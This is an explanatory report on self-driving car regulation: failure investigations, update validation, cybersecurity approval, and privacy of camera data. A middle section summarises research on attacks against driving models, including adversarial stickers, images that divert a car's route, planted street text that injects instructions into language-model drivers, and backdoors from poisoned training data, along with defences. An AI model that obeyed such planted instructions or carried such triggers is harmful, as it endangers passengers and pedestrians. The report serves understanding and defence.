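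NHTSA also requested "a brief explanation" of the decision-making behind each violation. If the video and drawings did not make the behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo had to add views of the perception, planning or other elements that influenced the decision. A company that fails to answer fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. US rules contain no general duty to explain a driving model's decisions, but this letter comes close to imposing one for one set of failures.

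Waymo's partly readable design makes such a request easier to answer. If the car predicted that a bus was about to pull away, Waymo can draw that prediction beside the video of the stationary bus. The maker of a single undivided network might have only the planned path to draw.

With a good recording, engineers can try to reproduce the failure by replaying the sensor data through the software version that was in the car. If the software again chooses to pass the bus, they can change one thing at a time to look for the cause. If it doesn't, the recording may lack something that mattered, such as the random numbers used in planning or the exact timing of messages between the car's computers.

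Engineers then replay the same data through the updated software. Because a recording does not react to the car, replay is reliable only until the new version acts differently from the old one. After that, they need a simulator. A correct first decision in replay is therefore weaker evidence of a fix than seeing the car wait until the bus has turned off its signals.

Even a complete recording may not settle whether the car did anything wrong. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered minor injuries. The car's records may show when it detected the child and when it braked. But NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) also concerns whether the car had been cautious enough, with other children and a crossing guard nearby at drop-off time. Judging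 that requires both an account of what the software did and a standard for how a careful driver approaches a school.

### How to show that an update removed the fault

A network retrained on recordings of its failures may learn the general rule engineers intended, or only how to handle similar scenes. It may also lose an ability it had. A change to one part of the system can cause trouble elsewhere even when engineers can describe the connection, as the change to the car's predictions did in the August 2025 release.

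An update can therefore pass the test that prompted it and still be unsatisfactory. The table lists four ways this could happen with school buses.

| Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|
| The update works only in scenes that engineers used to develop it | Test it on recordings they kept aside, and vary the bus, light and traffic |
| Another cause of the same behaviour remains | Count every bus the car wrongly passes, whatever the cause |
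| The car now makes the opposite mistake | Test buses parked without signals, and ambulances that need the car to move |
| Something unrelated has got worse | Repeat the regression tests |

Engineers repeat regression tests on every new release to check that it can still do what earlier versions could. They usually add each serious failure to these tests. But if they also train the network on those failures, passing the tests becomes weaker evidence, so they need some test examples that the training team has never used.

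Tests also have to include the conditions that produced the fault. A school transport official lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of tests in a parking lot, but said two or three more violations followed. Such a session can show whether the car recognises different buses, but it is less suited to finding a fault that depends on a queue of traffic, an approaching priority vehicle or a remote assistant's mistake.

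The final evidence has to come from the road, and rare faults require a lot of it. Suppose a fleet's cars wrongly pass one in every 1,000 stopped school buses they encounter. Under the clean-record formula, the updated fleet would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to rule out the old rate, and about 30,000 to show that the update had cut the rate by at least 90%. If engineers made another major change in the meantime, they would have to justify combining the encounters from both versions.

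Companies usually install a new release on a few cars first, which limits how many people are exposed if it goes badly wrong, but is much less useful for showing that a rare fault has been fixed. Waymo's fleet received about 1.7 school bus citations a week in autumn 2025. If Waymo had put an update that didn't fix the fault on a tenth of its cars for a week, those cars would probably have received no citations. Its internal monitoring would have found more incidents than the police did, but a short trial on a few cars could still miss a rare fault.

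A company can learn more by sending test cars, with a person at the wheel, to places where the fault is likely to appear. Waymo is continuing its freeway tests this way. The person can prevent a collision, but for the comparison to be fair, engineers have to count what the car would have done if the person had not intervened.

### How wide a temporary limit should be

A company can limit where its cars drive before it understands a failure, but it is hard to choose how much to restrict. If Waymo knew that its cars entered construction zones only on freeway ramps at night, it could ban driving on those ramps at night. Without knowing the cause, it has to restrict every condition in which the failure might plausibly happen. The restriction of 6 November was evidently too narrow, since three more cars entered a closed lane three days later. A well-tested explanation therefore helps the company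 as well as the regulator, because it justifies keeping more of the service open.

Weather limits are also harder to enforce than a geofence. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. According to NHTSA, while Waymo worked on a remedy, it tightened its weather limits and updated the maps for all affected cars by 20 April. Yet Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports.

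Keeping Waymo's cars off the roads at school travel times, as requested, would have inconvenienced passengers who were nowhere near a bus, but it would also have prevented most school bus incidents whatever their cause, including the one on 12 January. Waymo instead relied on its update having addressed the right cause. Given the incidents that followed, the temporary limit would have been safer until the company had evidence from real streets that the update worked.

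### What the maker does not know and what it does not tell

Outsiders may lack an explanation because the company has not found one or has chosen not to publish it. They cannot tell which from Tesla's reports on two fatal crashes. In October 2025 two Teslas stopped in moving freeway traffic, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles struck them, and both Tesla drivers died. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Tesla had verified that driver assistance was engaged in both cars, but blacked out the crash narratives, the software versions and the field on the system's operating area. Tesla said these contained confidential business information.

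The cars were using driver assistance, so a person was still responsible for watching the road. The system may not have caused either car to stop, even though it was engaged. The hidden narratives might describe a fault, an action by the driver or an investigation that found no cause. NHTSA can read the full reports, but independent researchers and the public cannot.

Companies have a legitimate reason to protect details that would help a competitor copy their system, but this is a weak reason to hide a software version number, which reveals almost nothing about the design. Outsiders could use that number to check whether failures cluster in one release, as the school bus incidents did after August 2025. A short account of what the car did before the crash would usually reveal little more than a witness could.

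The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, another system that a human must supervise, in April 2026. According to Popa, it sealed its safety review at Tesla's request to protect commercial secrets. The authority may have had good evidence for its decision, but the public cannot examine that evidence. If the authority published the test results and its reasons for accepting them, with sensitive design details removed, outside experts could look for gaps.

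When companies publish little, outsiders have to rely on what they can film. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a September 2026 petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, which included links to three videos. Such videos can prompt an investigation, but they cannot show how often the cars speed or whether an update has stopped the speeding.

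The best-known case of a company withholding what it knew is Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software had misjudged the collision. It then tried to pull over to make the situation safer and dragged the woman beneath it about 20 feet, causing further harm.

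Cruise employees soon knew about the dragging, but the company left it out of its first reports to NHTSA. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

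The fact missing from those reports was visible on video, so a better understanding of Cruise's neural networks would not have corrected the omission. Legal duties to report and penalties for leaving things out are the right remedy for that kind of omission. They help much less when a company has searched honestly and still does not know why its network failed. That company needs to run more experiments and limit its cars more tightly until it has results.

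A company could also blame an opaque network for a failure it has barely investigated, or use confidentiality to conceal that it has found no cause. Regulators can reduce this risk by asking for facts that any maker should have, whatever the car's design. These include what the car did, which software it was running, whether engineers reproduced the failure, what they changed, and how often the failure happened per encounter before and after the change. If the maker has not found the cause, it should have to write "unknown" in the public report and state what limits apply in the meantime.

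## How is the car protected from attack when its driving model is itself a target?

The failures at Waymo and Cruise did not involve an attacker. An attacker can break into a self-driving car's software, as with any connected device, or mislead its driving model without changing the software. Carmakers have well-developed defences against break-ins but much weaker ones against deception.

### The rules for any connected car

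*Governing autonomous vehicles* (Taeihagh and Lim, 2018) surveyed how governments were handling the risks of self-driving cars, including cyberattacks, and found mostly non-binding measures. Countries that apply *UN Regulation No. 155* (UNECE, 2025), including those of the European Union, have since made cybersecurity a condition of type approval.

The manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which is the set of processes it uses to find and control the risk of attack. The certificate is valid for up to three years. The manufacturer also needs approval for each type of vehicle. To get it, the manufacturer must assess the risks, put controls in place and test them, and the authority checks a sample of the controls on a real vehicle. After sale, the manufacturer must keep looking for new attacks and report at least once a year until no vehicle of that type is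 in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked in May 2026 what happens if the manufacturer closes down before then.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the manufacturer to record each software update's purpose, the functions it may affect, whether it affects the vehicle's approval, and confirmation that it passed its tests. UL's *Software Update Management Systems* explains that the manufacturer must also be able to restore the previous state if an update fails. The regulation does not bind a company that sells only in the United States, because the country has not joined the 1958 agreement.

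Engineering standards describe how to do this work. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes Regulation 155 as corresponding closely to ISO/SAE 21434, the main standard for vehicle cybersecurity. That standard includes a method for assessing threats.

### One threat assessment, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer assesses the over-the-air channel that carries new software to its cars. It starts by identifying the assets it needs to protect, including the driving software, the servers that distribute it and the secret key the company uses to sign each update.

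The engineers then list the threats to the update channel. Annex 5 of Regulation 155 names several. An attacker might send a fake update, alter the software before the update process begins, steal the key, or block the servers so that an urgent fix cannot reach the cars.

Carmakers rate each threat's impact on safety, finances, operations and privacy. A malicious update would get the highest safety rating because it could change how a whole fleet drives.

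Likelihood is harder to estimate because attacks don't happen at a steady rate that engineers could measure. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers instead rate how feasible an attack is, based on the time, skill, inside knowledge, equipment and opportunity it requires. Forging a signature without the key is practically impossible if the cryptography is sound, but deceiving an employee who can use the key may be much easier.

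The main control on updates is the digital signature. The company's computer reduces the update to a short fingerprint and signs that fingerprint with its secret key. The car recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone changed even one of the billions of numbers in a neural network, the fingerprint would no longer match and the car would reject the file.

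The last step is to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The table gives a simplified version of the result.

| Threat | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| A fake update | The car checks the signature | A flaw in the checking software |
| Software altered before signing | Limited staff access and independent review | A dishonest employee, or a change nobody notices |
| A stolen key | A hardware module that signs without revealing the key | Misuse of the module by someone with access |
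| Blocked servers | Backup servers and a recovery plan | Cars drive for longer with a known fault |

A valid signature shows that the company approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the network inside is safe. If the network learned something harmful in training, the company will sign it without knowing, and every car will accept it.

### What a learned driver adds

An attacker can change how a neural network drives without altering any code in the car, by changing its inputs, its training data, or a component that the manufacturer buys from a supplier. None of the examples in Annex 5 mentions training data or misleading road scenes. The closest examples cover parts built to enable an attack and interference with sensors. The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", so it still has to look for these attacks, but an assessor who checks only the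 listed examples could miss them.

### Misleading signs and images

Researchers have known for years that stickers or printed patterns can make a neural network misread a traffic sign. Most of them tested the network alone, and the attacks are often much less effective on a whole car.

The best evidence from real vehicles comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which tested four commercial car models against published attacks designed to hide stop signs and speed limit signs. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But some attacks worked every time against particular functions, so the owner of a vulnerable model is still at risk despite the low average.

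Wang and colleagues found that the cars remember a sign, once detected, until they have passed it. This makes it harder to hide a real sign, because the attacker has to fool the car every time it checks for signs, and easier to plant a false one, which has to work only once. Suppose a car checks ten times as it approaches, and each check is independent. A sticker that hides a sign on 90% of checks would hide it throughout the approach only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while a false sign that is detected on just 20% of checks would succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Successive checks are not really independent, which narrows the gap.

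Other parts of the car can also override a misled network. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving systems in the CARLA simulator. Some attacks changed the network's steering command but not the car's path, because a simple controller or a GPS-based rule corrected the command. Attacks that made the car stop carried over between systems more easily than attacks on its steering. A forced stop can kill on a freeway, as the two Tesla crashes of October 2025 showed.

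These safeguards do not always work. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used misleading images to divert a simulated car to a destination they had chosen on 34 of 39 routes. The car kept obeying traffic rules, so a runtime monitor that checks only for collisions and violations would not have intervened. A separate check of the car's position against the passenger's route might have caught the diversion. The physical test used only a toy-scale car, and the driving models relied mainly on cameras, so the result is weak evidence of how vulnerable a robotaxi would be if it also had lidar, radar and a detailed map.

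### Instructions that the car can read

Driving models that process language may treat text in the street as an instruction. In *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), misleading signs changed the decisions of DriveLM, a research driving system, in up to 81.8% of attempts on recorded street scenes. On a small robotic vehicle, the signs worked 88% to 93% of the time with one language model and 42% to 54% with another. In one case, the model still detected the pedestrians crossing the road but selected a turn towards them because a sign indicated a turn.

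Burbano and colleagues used general-purpose models that were not trained specifically for driving, and nobody has shown the same effect on a production robotaxi. In *Extended to Reality* (2026), attacks using planted text succeeded 43% to 50% of the time outdoors, less often than in an office or a home. That study asked models about single photographs and did not test driving. On this evidence, the weakness is real, but its size in commercial cars is unknown. A model may be more vulnerable if the path it plans closely follows its written reasoning.

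The simplest defence is to stop the model from reading text. Samarakoon and Muthugala (2026) tested this on sorting robots in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, and masking all text in the image blocked every attack. A second verification step blocked 85% to 100%, and a warning in the model's instructions blocked 75% to 100%, depending on the model. A sorting robot can probably manage without reading, but a car has to obey detour signs and workers holding stop boards. Burbano and colleagues point out that it also can't require proof of identity from people directing traffic, because anyone may have to do so in an emergency.

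The car therefore has to judge whether a sign applies to it. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a car told to drive ahead past a billboard showing the words "turn right" and an arrow. An unprotected model turned right, while a version with a separate step for judging signs classified the advertisement as irrelevant and drove on. This approach is more promising than ignoring text, but the judging step is itself a learned model that an attacker could try to fool.

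### Poisoned training data and bought-in models

An attacker who can alter training data may be able to plant a backdoor in the network. The network drives normally until it detects a hidden trigger, then does something harmful.

*BadDreamer* (2026) tested an attack on a world model, a network that predicts how a street scene will develop and passes its prediction to a planner. The attack altered up to 5% of the examples used to fine-tune the model. When a delivery rider of a particular appearance came towards the car, the attack succeeded in 86.2% of cases, so the planned path was no longer a safe response to the rider. The model's accuracy on ordinary scenes stayed about the same, so it would probably have passed a standard test.

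Things that only resembled the trigger could also activate the backdoor. A rider in different clothing did so 24.6% of the time, and a bicycle of the trigger's colour 31.4% of the time, so testers might find such a backdoor by chance. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes a backdoor that would be harder to find. Its trigger is a pattern of movement by several nearby vehicles, so searching the training images for a strange object would not reveal it, and the researchers trained the network to ignore patterns that were only similar.

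Both results come from research models. An attacker would need access to a real manufacturer's training data, which is probably difficult if the company records and labels everything itself. The attack is easier if the company uses public datasets or builds on a model that someone else trained, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo. A manufacturer can inspect such a model's files and test its behaviour, but may never see all the data used to train it. In a design like Waymo's, a backdoor in the shared foundation model might pass into both the Driver and the Critic.

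### Why opacity makes defence harder

Inspection cannot rule out a backdoor in a neural network, because the backdoor is spread across the network's numerical weights, whereas a malicious program contains a harmful line that a reviewer can, at least in principle, find.

An attacker can choose a trigger that never appears in ordinary traffic and wait until it is useful, so even hundreds of millions of safe miles would be almost no evidence that the model lacks such a trigger.

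An attack may look like an ordinary mistake. If a car drives through a stop sign, its driving model may have been trained on too few faded signs, someone may have put a sticker on the sign, or the training data may have contained a backdoor. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep data for investigating cyberattacks, but a log of network connections would show no intrusion in any of these cases.

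Besides the car's records, investigators would need the sign, if possible before someone cleans or replaces it. They could rerun the recording with a clean sign. If the car then stopped, the marks probably made the difference, though the test could not show whether the person who made them intended an attack. That matters for the repair, because more examples of marked signs may fix an ordinary weakness, but retraining on poisoned data may teach the network the same backdoor again.

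### What each control leaves open

No single control covers all of these attacks, so a manufacturer needs several.

| Control | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance (records of where training data came from and who changed it) | Finding and removing suspect data | Bad data from a trusted source |
| Signed models | Changes made after approval | Anything the network learned before approval |
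| Several types of sensor | False images that radar or lidar contradicts | Colours and words, which the car reads mainly with cameras |
| Anomaly detection | Inputs that look unlike normal driving | False alarms, and attackers who know the detector |
| Red-team tests, in which experts attack the car | Weaknesses that a skilled attacker could find | Attacks that the team does not think of |
| Protected remote operations | Stolen accounts and false commands | Dishonest or deceived staff |
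| A plan for halting the fleet | Limiting harm once an attack is known | Harm before anyone notices, and cars that stop in bad places |

Anomaly detection has given good results in simulation. *AD²* (2026) found that disturbing only some of a camera's frames made end-to-end models drive significantly worse, and that a small additional network could detect the disturbance. But the simulated attackers did not know about the detector, and a real attacker might design an attack to avoid it. The researchers suggest switching to a backup controller when the detector raises an alarm, but have not yet tested this.

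False alarms could be a serious problem across a fleet. If a detector checked ten frames a second and wrongly raised an alarm once in 100,000 frames, each car would have a false alarm about every 2.8 hours, and a fleet of 4,000 cars would have about 1,400 an hour. The cars could not stop for every one, so the company would have to require several alarms in a row or use a milder response, such as slowing down.

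Red-team tests need to include the whole car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but could still fail to affect the complete driving system. A company that tested only the detector might spend its money on the wrong defence. Companies also have to repeat the tests after retraining, and they have less time to do so when a security patch is urgent.

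### Remote commands and the power to stop a fleet

Attackers could also reach a car through the people who assist it remotely, and the danger depends on how much control those people have. Under the European Commission's rules, a remote operator may ask a car to make a safe stop or change its route, but may not drive it. Someone who took over the operator's computer could therefore strand passengers or send them to the wrong place, but could not steer. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at low speed, so someone who stole one of their accounts could do more direct harm.

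In an April 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK identified a gap in Regulation 155 that affects these commands. Manufacturers have to manage risks from their suppliers, but a company operating a robotaxi service is a customer. If attackers broke into the operator's systems, they could send unauthorised requests to the cars, and the regulation does not define how to manage this risk. The UK proposed that manufacturers identify such risks and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need. This seems sensible, although a manufacturer can enforce that minimum only if its cars refuse requests from workstations that do not meet it.

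A company that discovers an attack may have to stop every car quickly. It should decide beforehand who can give the order, what evidence they need and where the cars should go, because San Francisco's power cut showed how much trouble stationary robotaxis can cause. The stop command is also a target, since an attacker who gained control of it could block a city's streets without hacking the cars themselves. Requiring two people to approve the command would make misuse harder but would also delay an emergency stop.

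Restarting the service after a poisoning attack is also difficult. The company can undo a faulty update by returning to the previous version, but after poisoning it first has to work out which versions learned from the bad data. Without good provenance records, it may not know how far back to go.

### US limits on Chinese and Russian software

If inspection cannot rule out a hidden trigger, a government may prefer to restrict who supplies the software. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted suppliers from China and Russia. According to BIS's *Connected Vehicles*, the concern is that either country could compel companies to share data or allow remote access to cars in the United States.

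The connected vehicles rule covers software for automated driving and for communication with the outside world. Since 17 March 2026, companies have needed an authorisation to sell cars with such software if a Chinese or Russian entity designed, developed, manufactured or supplied it, according to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026). If the software has a foreign connection, the manufacturer must declare, at least 60 days before import or sale, that it has checked its suppliers and complies with the rule. Restrictions on communication hardware start with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year. The rule exempts vehicles already on the road and applies only to those under 10,001 pounds, so it does not cover heavy driverless trucks.

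This approach has an advantage for opaque systems, because regulators can check a supplier's ownership more easily than search a network for a backdoor. But it does not protect against a dishonest employee or a hacked supplier in any other country. Regulators also learn little from a company's ownership about where its training data came from, and manufacturers have a less clear way to trace every influence on a network than to trace who wrote its code.

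The exemption for older software could also create a security problem. Components from before 17 March 2026 remain legal if no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters them afterwards. If someone finds a flaw in one, its original engineers may not be allowed to fix it, and the manufacturer will then have to find someone else who understands the code.

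## What may be done with the data the car collects?

The US limits on Chinese and Russian software are partly meant to keep foreign governments from getting data from American cars. They do not restrict what carmakers do with the data, which falls mostly under privacy law.

Waymo's Jaguar I-PACE robotaxis have 29 cameras as well as lidar and radar, according to SlashGear's *Idling Waymo Robotaxis Catch The Attention Of Houston Police*. These cameras film number plates, the fronts of houses and the faces of people on the pavement. Inside the car, cameras and microphones can record the passengers, and Waymo links each ride to a user account.

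To drive, the car needs most of this data for only a few seconds. Companies keep some of it longer to train their models and investigate crashes. International Business Times UK's *Can Your Robotaxi Snitch on You?* reports that Waymo's support staff may watch live video in urgent situations, and that the company uses recordings to find lost property and check the car's condition after a trip. Some carmakers have sold data about their drivers.

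No company could keep all the data its cars collect. The seven cameras in Tesla's system, for example, produce about 4.5 terabytes an hour before compression, at one byte per pixel. Software in the car therefore has to select which moments to save. That selection affects the privacy of the people filmed and the evidence engineers will have later.

### One clip, from the street to the model

Suppose a robotaxi in a European city brakes hard because a woman steps off the kerb and then steps back. The car saves and uploads a short clip. If someone could identify her from the clip, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies.

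The robotaxi company decides why and how to use the clip, so under the GDPR it is the controller, the party responsible for the data. Responsibility is less clear with a privately owned car. In February 2023 the Dutch data protection authority finished investigating Tesla's Sentry Mode, which films suspicious activity around a parked car. It found that the cars' owners, not Tesla, were legally responsible for the recordings, according to *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (Stecklow, Cunningham and Jin, 2023). It did not fine Tesla, which had made changes such as pulsing the headlights to warn passers-by. Holding the owner responsible makes sense for recordings the owner chooses to make. But a manufacturer that takes a clip to train its own network has chosen the purpose itself, so it would probably be the controller for that use.

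The company cannot ask everyone on the street for consent, so it will usually rely on "legitimate interests". It has to show that its purpose is lawful, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that the woman's interests do not outweigh its own. The case is fairly strong for a clip used to train a network on how people hesitate at kerbs, but much weaker if a clip without her face would work as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that companies may rely on this ground to develop AI.

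| Stage | Who is responsible | Likely legal ground | How long | What deletion achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | The robotaxi company | Legitimate interests | Seconds | Removes the images completely |
| Saved clip | The same company | A legal duty, if the law requires the record; otherwise legitimate interests | Until engineers have finished investigating | Removes the clip and the evidence in it |
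| Training set | The same company, including for contractors who label clips on its instructions | Legitimate interests | As long as the company can justify | Keeps the clip out of future training |
| Trained model | The company that trained it, and any company that uses it | Legitimate interests, if the model still holds personal data | Until the company replaces the model | Depends on retraining |

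The GDPR allows a company to keep personal data only as long as its purpose for using the data requires, which could mean years for training. It does not set a specific number of days for any of these stages.

The woman can ask the company to delete the clip, but she may not know it exists, and the company may be unable to find it. Waymo says it does not use facial recognition. A company with the same policy could not search for her face, so she would have to say where and when the car passed her. The GDPR does not require a company to collect more information just to identify her. A policy that protects her from being recognised therefore also makes it harder for her to use her right to deletion.

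### Taking a person out of a trained model

Deleting the clip keeps it out of later training, but the current model has already learned from it. The clip's effect is probably tiny and spread across many of the network's numbers, so engineers cannot find and reverse it. In a design like Waymo's, the effect may also have passed from the foundation model to the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic.

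How much this matters to the woman depends on what the model can produce. A network that outputs only a path has no obvious way to reveal her face, but a simulator that generates video of streets might reproduce it. Researchers have recovered near-copies of training pictures from image generators, mostly pictures that appeared many times in the training data. A model is therefore unlikely to reproduce a single clip, but someone filmed by robotaxis at the same bus stop every morning may be at more risk.

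In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from it is insignificant. A company can't establish this by inspecting an opaque network, so it has to try to extract the data and document that it failed. If a company trained its model unlawfully, an authority may order it to delete the data or even the model.

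The surest way to remove the clip's influence is to train a new network from scratch without it. That network would count as a new release, though, with almost no mileage of its own, and the company would have to repeat its tests. A company that did this for every request would never have a model with a long safety record. It makes more sense to remove the clip from the training set at once and wait for the next scheduled retraining. This works only if that retraining starts from scratch, because a network that started from the old weights would keep the clip's influence.

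Engineers could reduce the retraining needed to delete a clip by dividing the recordings into 20 parts, training a separate network on each, and combining the networks' outputs. To remove a clip, they would retrain only the network that had learned from it. But each network would learn from only a twentieth of the data, so it would probably perform worse in rare situations. Faster methods adjust a trained network so that it behaves as if it had never received the clip. It's hard to verify that these methods have worked, and the adjustment could change how the car behaves near other pedestrians.

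A company in the United States could also have to delete a whole model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures. A similar order against a robotaxi company could force it to take its cars off the road or return to an older model that drives less safely.

### What Europe and China require of carmakers

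The main European guidance for the industry, the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021), gives limited guidance on data about passers-by. According to CMS's *EDPB issues guidelines on Connected Cars*, it focuses on data processed inside the vehicle and exchanged with personal devices such as phones. It does not cover filming in public places, on which national laws differ.

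The guidelines matter more to owners and passengers than to people outside the car. Zanfir-Fortuna and Colbert, in *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Connected Cars Focus on Data Protection by Design*, identify the treatment of Article 5 of the ePrivacy Directive as a key point of the 2020 draft. That article requires a company to get consent before it reads information stored on a user's device, which includes a connected car, unless the reading is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. An owner may therefore have to agree before the manufacturer copies data for research, but the owner cannot consent on behalf of a woman standing at the kerb.

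China's rules on vehicle data, in force on a trial basis since October 2021, require carmakers to anonymise images of people outside the car before sending them off the vehicle if they cannot get those people's consent. They can do this by, for example, deleting the frames or obscuring the faces. The rules also encourage companies to process data inside the vehicle and to leave cabin recording off unless the driver turns it on.

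In China, video that shows faces or number plates outside the car counts as "important data". Companies have to store it in the country and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. The rules serve state security as well as privacy. Stecklow and colleagues report that some Chinese government compounds have banned Teslas because of their cameras. The limits on sending data abroad may prevent a company that develops one model for several countries from combining all its recordings, leaving it with less training data for the streets where it wants to drive.

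### What General Motors did with its drivers' data

US enforcement has so far mostly concerned data about drivers. The largest case involves ordinary cars made by General Motors (GM), but its principles apply to any connected vehicle.

GM promoted Smart Driver, a feature of its OnStar navigation and roadside-help service, as a way for drivers to improve their driving. According to Hunton's *General Motors Settles Multistate Driver Privacy Claims* (2026), state attorneys general alleged that GM sold participants' data for insurance-related uses, and that nearly 10.3 million drivers were enrolled between 2016 and 2024. GM's app wrongly told more than 370,000 of them that they were not enrolled. The complaint, as summarised in National Law Review's *General Motors Inks $220M Settlement Over Drivers’ Data* (2026), alleged that GM recorded a car's precise position every three seconds. At that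 rate, a half-hour drive would yield about 600 positions, enough to show which clinic or school the driver had visited.

| Case | Date | Payment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Announced January 2025, since made final | None | No disclosure of location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years; duties on consent, access and deletion for 20 years |
| California | 8 May 2026, subject to court approval | $12.75 million | No sale of driving data to such agencies for five years; deletion of most retained data within 180 days |
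| 35 states and the District of Columbia | 29 October 2026 | $220 million | Express consent before collecting or disclosing driving and location data; a privacy programme with outside assessments |

The FTC's order lasts 20 years, partly so that drivers can obtain and delete their data and, where the car allows it, turn off the collection of precise locations. GM must also oversee how dealers enrol customers, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors*. GM did not admit wrongdoing in the multistate case, and none of the $220 million goes to the drivers.

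The California case is the most relevant to training data. According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), GM kept location and driving data long after it needed them to run OnStar, then sold them for a different purpose. The state's main privacy law has limited both practices since 2023, and this was the attorney general's first action to enforce the law's data minimisation rule. In *California Announces Largest CCPA Penalty to Date* (2026), the law firm Akin advises businesses to review their privacy disclosures before they reuse old data for AI. For example, a robotaxi company that kept cabin video to find lost phones would take a risk if it later used the video to train a model. The case ended in a settlement, so no court has decided how far the law's limits go.

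Deletion also becomes harder once data have left the company. California's settlement requires GM to ask two data brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions, to delete what they bought. The multistate agreement is stricter, according to Sheppard's *GM's $220 Million Multistate Privacy Settlement Follows FTC And California Actions* (2026). GM cannot share more data with a company until that company confirms in writing that it has deleted what it received or has a legal reason to keep it. California says the brokers wanted the data to develop a product that rated drivers. Deleting the records would not by itself remove their influence on a product already developed from them.

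Smaller penalties suggest that GM was not the only company with problems. The Los Angeles Times' *General Motors to pay $12.5 million to settle claims* (2026) reports that California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500 in 2025 and Ford $375,703 in March 2026.

Insurers can have a legitimate need for some data from a self-driving car. In Britain, they want to know whether a person or the system was driving at the time of a crash. This requires a record of who was in control around the crash, which is far less data than a history of every journey. Mondaq's *The UK's automated vehicles (AV) regime is moving into its next phase* (2026) describes insurers' access as still unsettled in September.

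### Who watches the clips

Someone at the company may have to look at footage of the woman at the kerb and draw a box around her. Stecklow and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2022, groups of Tesla employees shared recordings from customers' cars on an internal messaging system. One recording showed a naked man approaching a car. Another, which spread around an office in San Mateo, showed a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle.

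The journalists contacted more than 300 former employees. Nine described the sharing, but some others said the only sharing they had seen was for work, so the report shows that it happened but not how common it was. Tesla had told customers that recordings were anonymous, but seven former employees said their software could show where a recording was made, which might reveal where the owner lived.

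The recording of the crash with the child was presumably also very useful to engineers. A company that deleted every distressing or intimate recording would lose much of its evidence about serious failures, so it has to control who can open these recordings rather than delete them all.

On 14 April 2023, Markey and Blumenthal asked Tesla whether its executives had known about the sharing and what they had done to stop it (*Letter to Tesla on Vehicle Camera Recordings*, 2023). Henry Yeh, who owned a Model Y, tried to bring a class action. In *Yeh v. Tesla, Inc* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Tesla's motion to send the claims to individual arbitration, because Yeh had accepted an arbitration clause when ordering the car. Tesla had also argued that Yeh did not allege that anyone had misused video from his own car. An owner could hardly know whether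 this had happened, since the company would hold any record of who opened a clip.

### When the police want the footage

Waymo says it generally requires a valid warrant before it gives video to the police. In 2025 Los Angeles police obtained a clip from a Waymo car that showed a human driver hitting a pedestrian and fleeing. They posted it on YouTube to ask for help finding the driver, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. Publishing the clip also exposed anyone else recognisable in it.

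It is unclear how often police obtain data from Waymo's cars. NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) cites nearly 290,000 government requests to Google in the first half of 2025, more than 80% of which led to some disclosure, but those figures cover all of Google's services as well as Waymo. Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You’re Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant* reports that police have used robotaxi footage in protest investigations, always with a warrant or subpoena. But NPR reports no evidence that they did so after the 2025 protests in Los Angeles, where demonstrators vandalised Waymo cars.

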